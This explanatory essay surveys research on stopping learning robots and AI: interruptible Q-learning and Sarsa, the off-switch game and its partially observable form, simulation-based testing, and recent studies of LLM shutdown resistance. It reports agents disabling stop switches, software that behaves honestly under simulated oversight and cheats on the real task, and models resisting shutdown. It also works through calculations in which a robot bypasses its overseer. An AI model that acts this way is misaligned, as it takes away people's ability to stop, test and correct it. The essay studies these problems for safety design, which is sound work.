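The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. If we ignore γ and everything after the first box, Q-learning values going outside at 1 however often it rains, because the robot's best act once outside is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Sarsa values going outside at only 0.5, because it uses the act the robot actually takes next, which is carrying a box half the time and walking back in for nothing the other half. Sorting boxes inside is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

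Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, it should use the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the stop forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version is interruptible.

Rainbow is based on Q-learning, which explains why it left the button alone in the warehouse test. But to get this result, Leike and colleagues had to adjust their program to record the move the robot actually made when the stop took over, not the one its software had proposed. Whether a robot tampers with its stop can therefore depend on which move the program records, a detail that a programmer might easily get wrong.

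### Ignoring the stop and ignoring damage

Leike and colleagues thought the difference might be that Sarsa learns the value of its own current behaviour, whereas Q-learning can learn the best behaviour while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation fails by testing two versions of Sarsa. Both learn from current behaviour, but the "empirical" version learns from the act the robot was forced to take, and the "virtual" version from the act it would have chosen. Only the empirical version disabled the switch. The paper also tested evolution strategies, which try many variants of the software and keep those with the highest total score.

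| Method | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The last column comes from a test in which the robot can cross a square with a bottle of whisky on it. Drinking the whisky earns the robot a small reward but makes many of its later moves random, so it has trouble reaching its goal. Robots trained with the methods that leave the switch alone also drink the whisky, because these methods plan as if the robot will always carry out its chosen actions. A care robot trained this way might leave its stop button alone but fail to learn that its lifting technique was wearing out a shoulder motor.

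Langlois and Everitt explain that one method can handle both stops and damage if designers can treat them differently. The software should treat a stop as a change to the robot's action and damage as a change in the world, so the designers need to know in advance which events are stops and which are damage.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof for Q-learning assumes that the stop sometimes fails to take effect when someone presses the button, which is awkward for anyone who builds emergency stops. If a stop always kept the robot from going past a certain point, the robot would never learn what lay beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore limit the chance that the stop takes effect, and let that chance rise towards 1 as the robot learns. On the slowest version of one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, a robot with its button held down would still follow its own plan on about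 one step in 14 after a million steps.

ISO 13850 would not allow such a stop on a machine. Designers can make the stop work every time and accept that the robot will never explore some situations. This is usually a small loss, since a warehouse robot that always comes in when it rains doesn't need to know how to carry boxes in the rain. But the proof no longer fully covers such a robot.

The proof also assumes that the robot keeps trying every act in every situation forever, which nobody could allow around Mrs Hill, and that its designers have chosen the right rewards. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every kind of method can be made interruptible, particularly those that search directly for high-scoring behaviour. A2C, which disabled the stop in the warehouse, is one of these. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes hiding the stop instead. Pressing the button moves the software into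 a simulated world where it continues to earn reward, so it loses nothing by being stopped. This works only if the software cannot detect the change.

A method that ignores interruptions does not work for planned stops, because the robot has to take them into account without resisting them. If a care home switches its robot off at 2 am every night, the robot should not begin lifting a patient at 1.59. Homes with several learning robots have a further problem, because one robot may learn from the way people stop another. The 2017 work on multi-agent learning proposes a separate definition of interruptibility for such groups.

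### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the robot a reason to keep its switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can bypass the switch and act immediately, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

Suppose the act has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. The person knows which it is and always chooses correctly.

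| Robot's choice | If the act is good | If the act is harmful | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the person prevents a loss of 10 in 40 percent of cases. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure its act is good gains slightly by waiting, since waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8. The gain disappears only when the robot is certain.

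The robot must also treat a button press as evidence about whether it should act. If it modelled a press as a random event with probability q, waiting would be worth only (1 − q) × 2, which is never more than acting is worth. The simulated warehouse robot was in roughly this position, since it treated the stop as just a hazard in the corridor.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the act is good or harmful. Waiting is then worth

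0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2, the value of acting immediately, when e is 0.4. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting is better as long as the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. This is the same threshold as for escalation when asking has no downside and answers arrive at once.

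The threshold becomes very demanding when the robot is confident. A robot that is 99 percent sure should bypass anyone who errs more than 1 percent of the time, and few human supervisors are that reliable. If the robot's confidence is misplaced, it will bypass people when they most need to stop it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes keep a person from stopping it. For example, they think it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. That is sensible for a toddler, but the same calculation could lead a care robot to bypass Mrs Hill's stop because it had classified her as confused, even if she was right that the robot was hurting her.

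Designers could make the robot less confident, but too much doubt makes it useless. A robot that was as unsure about bringing Mrs Hill bleach as about bringing her tea would not know which to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that doubt reduces a robot's usefulness faster when it has more actions to choose from, so the trade-off is harder for a household robot than for one with a single job.

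Their model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot could find out in another way, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

### When the robot knows something the person does not

In the off-switch game, the person knows whether the act is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

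| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she has to decide without knowing which code it has. With version 1.0, approving is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, approving is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average over the four combinations is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

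She and the assistant do better if it runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and waits only when it has the code for version 2.0. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Under this plan, which is the best one, the assistant bypasses her half the time, even though it has exactly the same aims as she does and she makes no mistakes with the information she has.

The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She would then approve only the two matching combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that a person can always keep the decision if the AI can pass on everything it has observed. In some of their games, however, partial communication makes the best plan involve less waiting. A care robot that can send the nurse only a short message might therefore have more reason to act alone than one that can send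 her all its evidence.

Some newer proposals do not depend on the robot being unsure whether its act is good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and penalises any act that permanently removes future options, including the option of switching the AI off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an AI's goal so that it accepts shutdown even when it can represent itself and its switch. These methods would help with a robot that was wrongly certain its act was good. But a penalty for disabling a switch works only if the robot can predict which acts will disable it, and these may include parking with the button against a wall.

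### Is the red button too late?

All these proposals start once someone has a reason to press the button. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, object that none of them explains how anyone would detect the wrongdoing that would justify pressing it. People who wait until the robot has begun to do harm can only limit the damage, and to press the button earlier they need some way of knowing what the robot is about to do.

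One of their examples is a rescue robot that earns its score by reporting the locations of wounded people. It learns that wounding someone healthy gives it one more location to report. People could stop an interruptible version of this robot, but probably only after it had wounded somebody. It might also wound people where nobody was watching.

Arnold and Scheutz propose continual testing in simulation. A separate layer of the system copies the robot's software from time to time and puts the copy through simulated situations that are ethically difficult, while the original keeps working. If the copy does something seriously wrong, the layer brings the real robot to a safe state and shuts it down. The robot's own software cannot control the layer and, ideally, cannot detect that a test is taking place.

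This could catch the rescue robot before it hurt anyone, but someone still has to imagine the situation and specify the right response. The simulation would also have to be very realistic, which is much harder for Mrs Hill's bedroom than for the web server in another of Arnold and Scheutz's examples.

An experiment by Langlois and Everitt shows why it matters to hide from software whether it is in a simulation. Whenever the software chose the real task, a supervisor simulated its behaviour and aborted the task if it cheated in the simulation. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced software that did the simulated task honestly and cheated in the real one. The software had a label identifying which world it was in, but a robot without one might still detect small differences, such as simulated people who never cough.

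Arnold and Scheutz concede that passing their test does not guarantee ethical behaviour, and they accept a red button as one form of backup. Leike and colleagues warn that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. Tests and a stop therefore complement each other. If tests caught 90 of 100 dangerous faults and people stopped half the remaining robots in time, five faults would lead to harm. Without the stop, ten would, and without the tests, 50 would. In practice the stop would probably help less than this, because a fault subtle enough to pass the tests may also be hard for a nurse to notice.

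### Where present systems stand

Some robots now get their plans from large language models, which learn partly from rewards for completing tasks. Schlatter (2026) reports in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some current models have resisted shutdown in tests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models and found that most stopped nearly every time when they could verify the request, though none did so in every scenario.

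Resistance to shutdown seems to have more to do with unfinished work than with self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traces one case to a misguided attempt to complete the main task, and reports that the resistance stopped once the instructions gave shutdown priority. In simulated trials in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, however, clear instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

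Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that such findings are weak evidence that future AI would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. Thorstad suggests that an AI that cared about people at all would take an urgent request to stop as a sign of danger. That is a fair reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about ordinary robots. A robot that would stop for anything it classified as an emergency can still hurt someone by finishing a movement it should have abandoned.

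Obeying every request to stop would be a fault too. When Biyani and colleagues gave the models no way to check who had sent a request, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 out of 32 forged requests. If a robot had a similar weakness, a prankster could halt it by taping a note to a door. A robot's software may reasonably require proof before it abandons a task because of a written message, but its emergency button should never require any.

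Developers now also train for willingness to stop, and one line of research aims for agents that are neutral about how long they run. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which simulated agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. The training rewards an agent for collecting as many coins as it can, however long the game is, and for showing no preference between long and short games. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

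Thorstad objects that neutrality can reduce an agent's reward. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten, a neutral agent plays each half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always plays the long game and collects ten. By the same logic, a care robot that was neutral about how long it ran might not recharge its battery before the night shift. Makers would have to treat recharging as an exception or leave it to a separate program.

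### Keeping the stop out of the robot's control

None of these methods guarantees that a robot will leave its stop alone, so makers should put the stop outside the learning system's control. Factory robots already have an independent safety circuit that can cut power to the motors no matter what the software has learned, including anything about the judgement of the person pressing the button.

A robot is easier to stop than AI in general. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI runs across many computers, so it has no single off switch, and companies are experimenting with several layers of defence instead. A robot's motors are all in one body, so someone standing next to it can stop them even if the software that plans its movements runs in a distant data centre.

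A robot whose stop button is wired separately can still use its body to avoid the button. It could learn to work with the button facing a wall, or to keep away from the nurse who stops it most often, much as the warehouse robot learned to stay indoors. Makers can fit buttons on several sides and give staff a wireless stop. They should also compare the robot's habits before and after each round of training and investigate changes, such as passing the nurses' station half as often.

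The makers can also stop the robot from learning while it is in use. Orseau and Armstrong point out that interruptions are mainly a problem for a robot that learns while people are interrupting it. If the makers fix its behaviour beforehand, the robot cannot learn from a stop, but it will also be slower to adapt to Mrs Hill. The makers can still use its records to train the next version, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes is likely to introduce another bias. If the makers deleted every lift that a nurse had stopped, for example, the next version would learn only from lifts that nobody had needed to stop.
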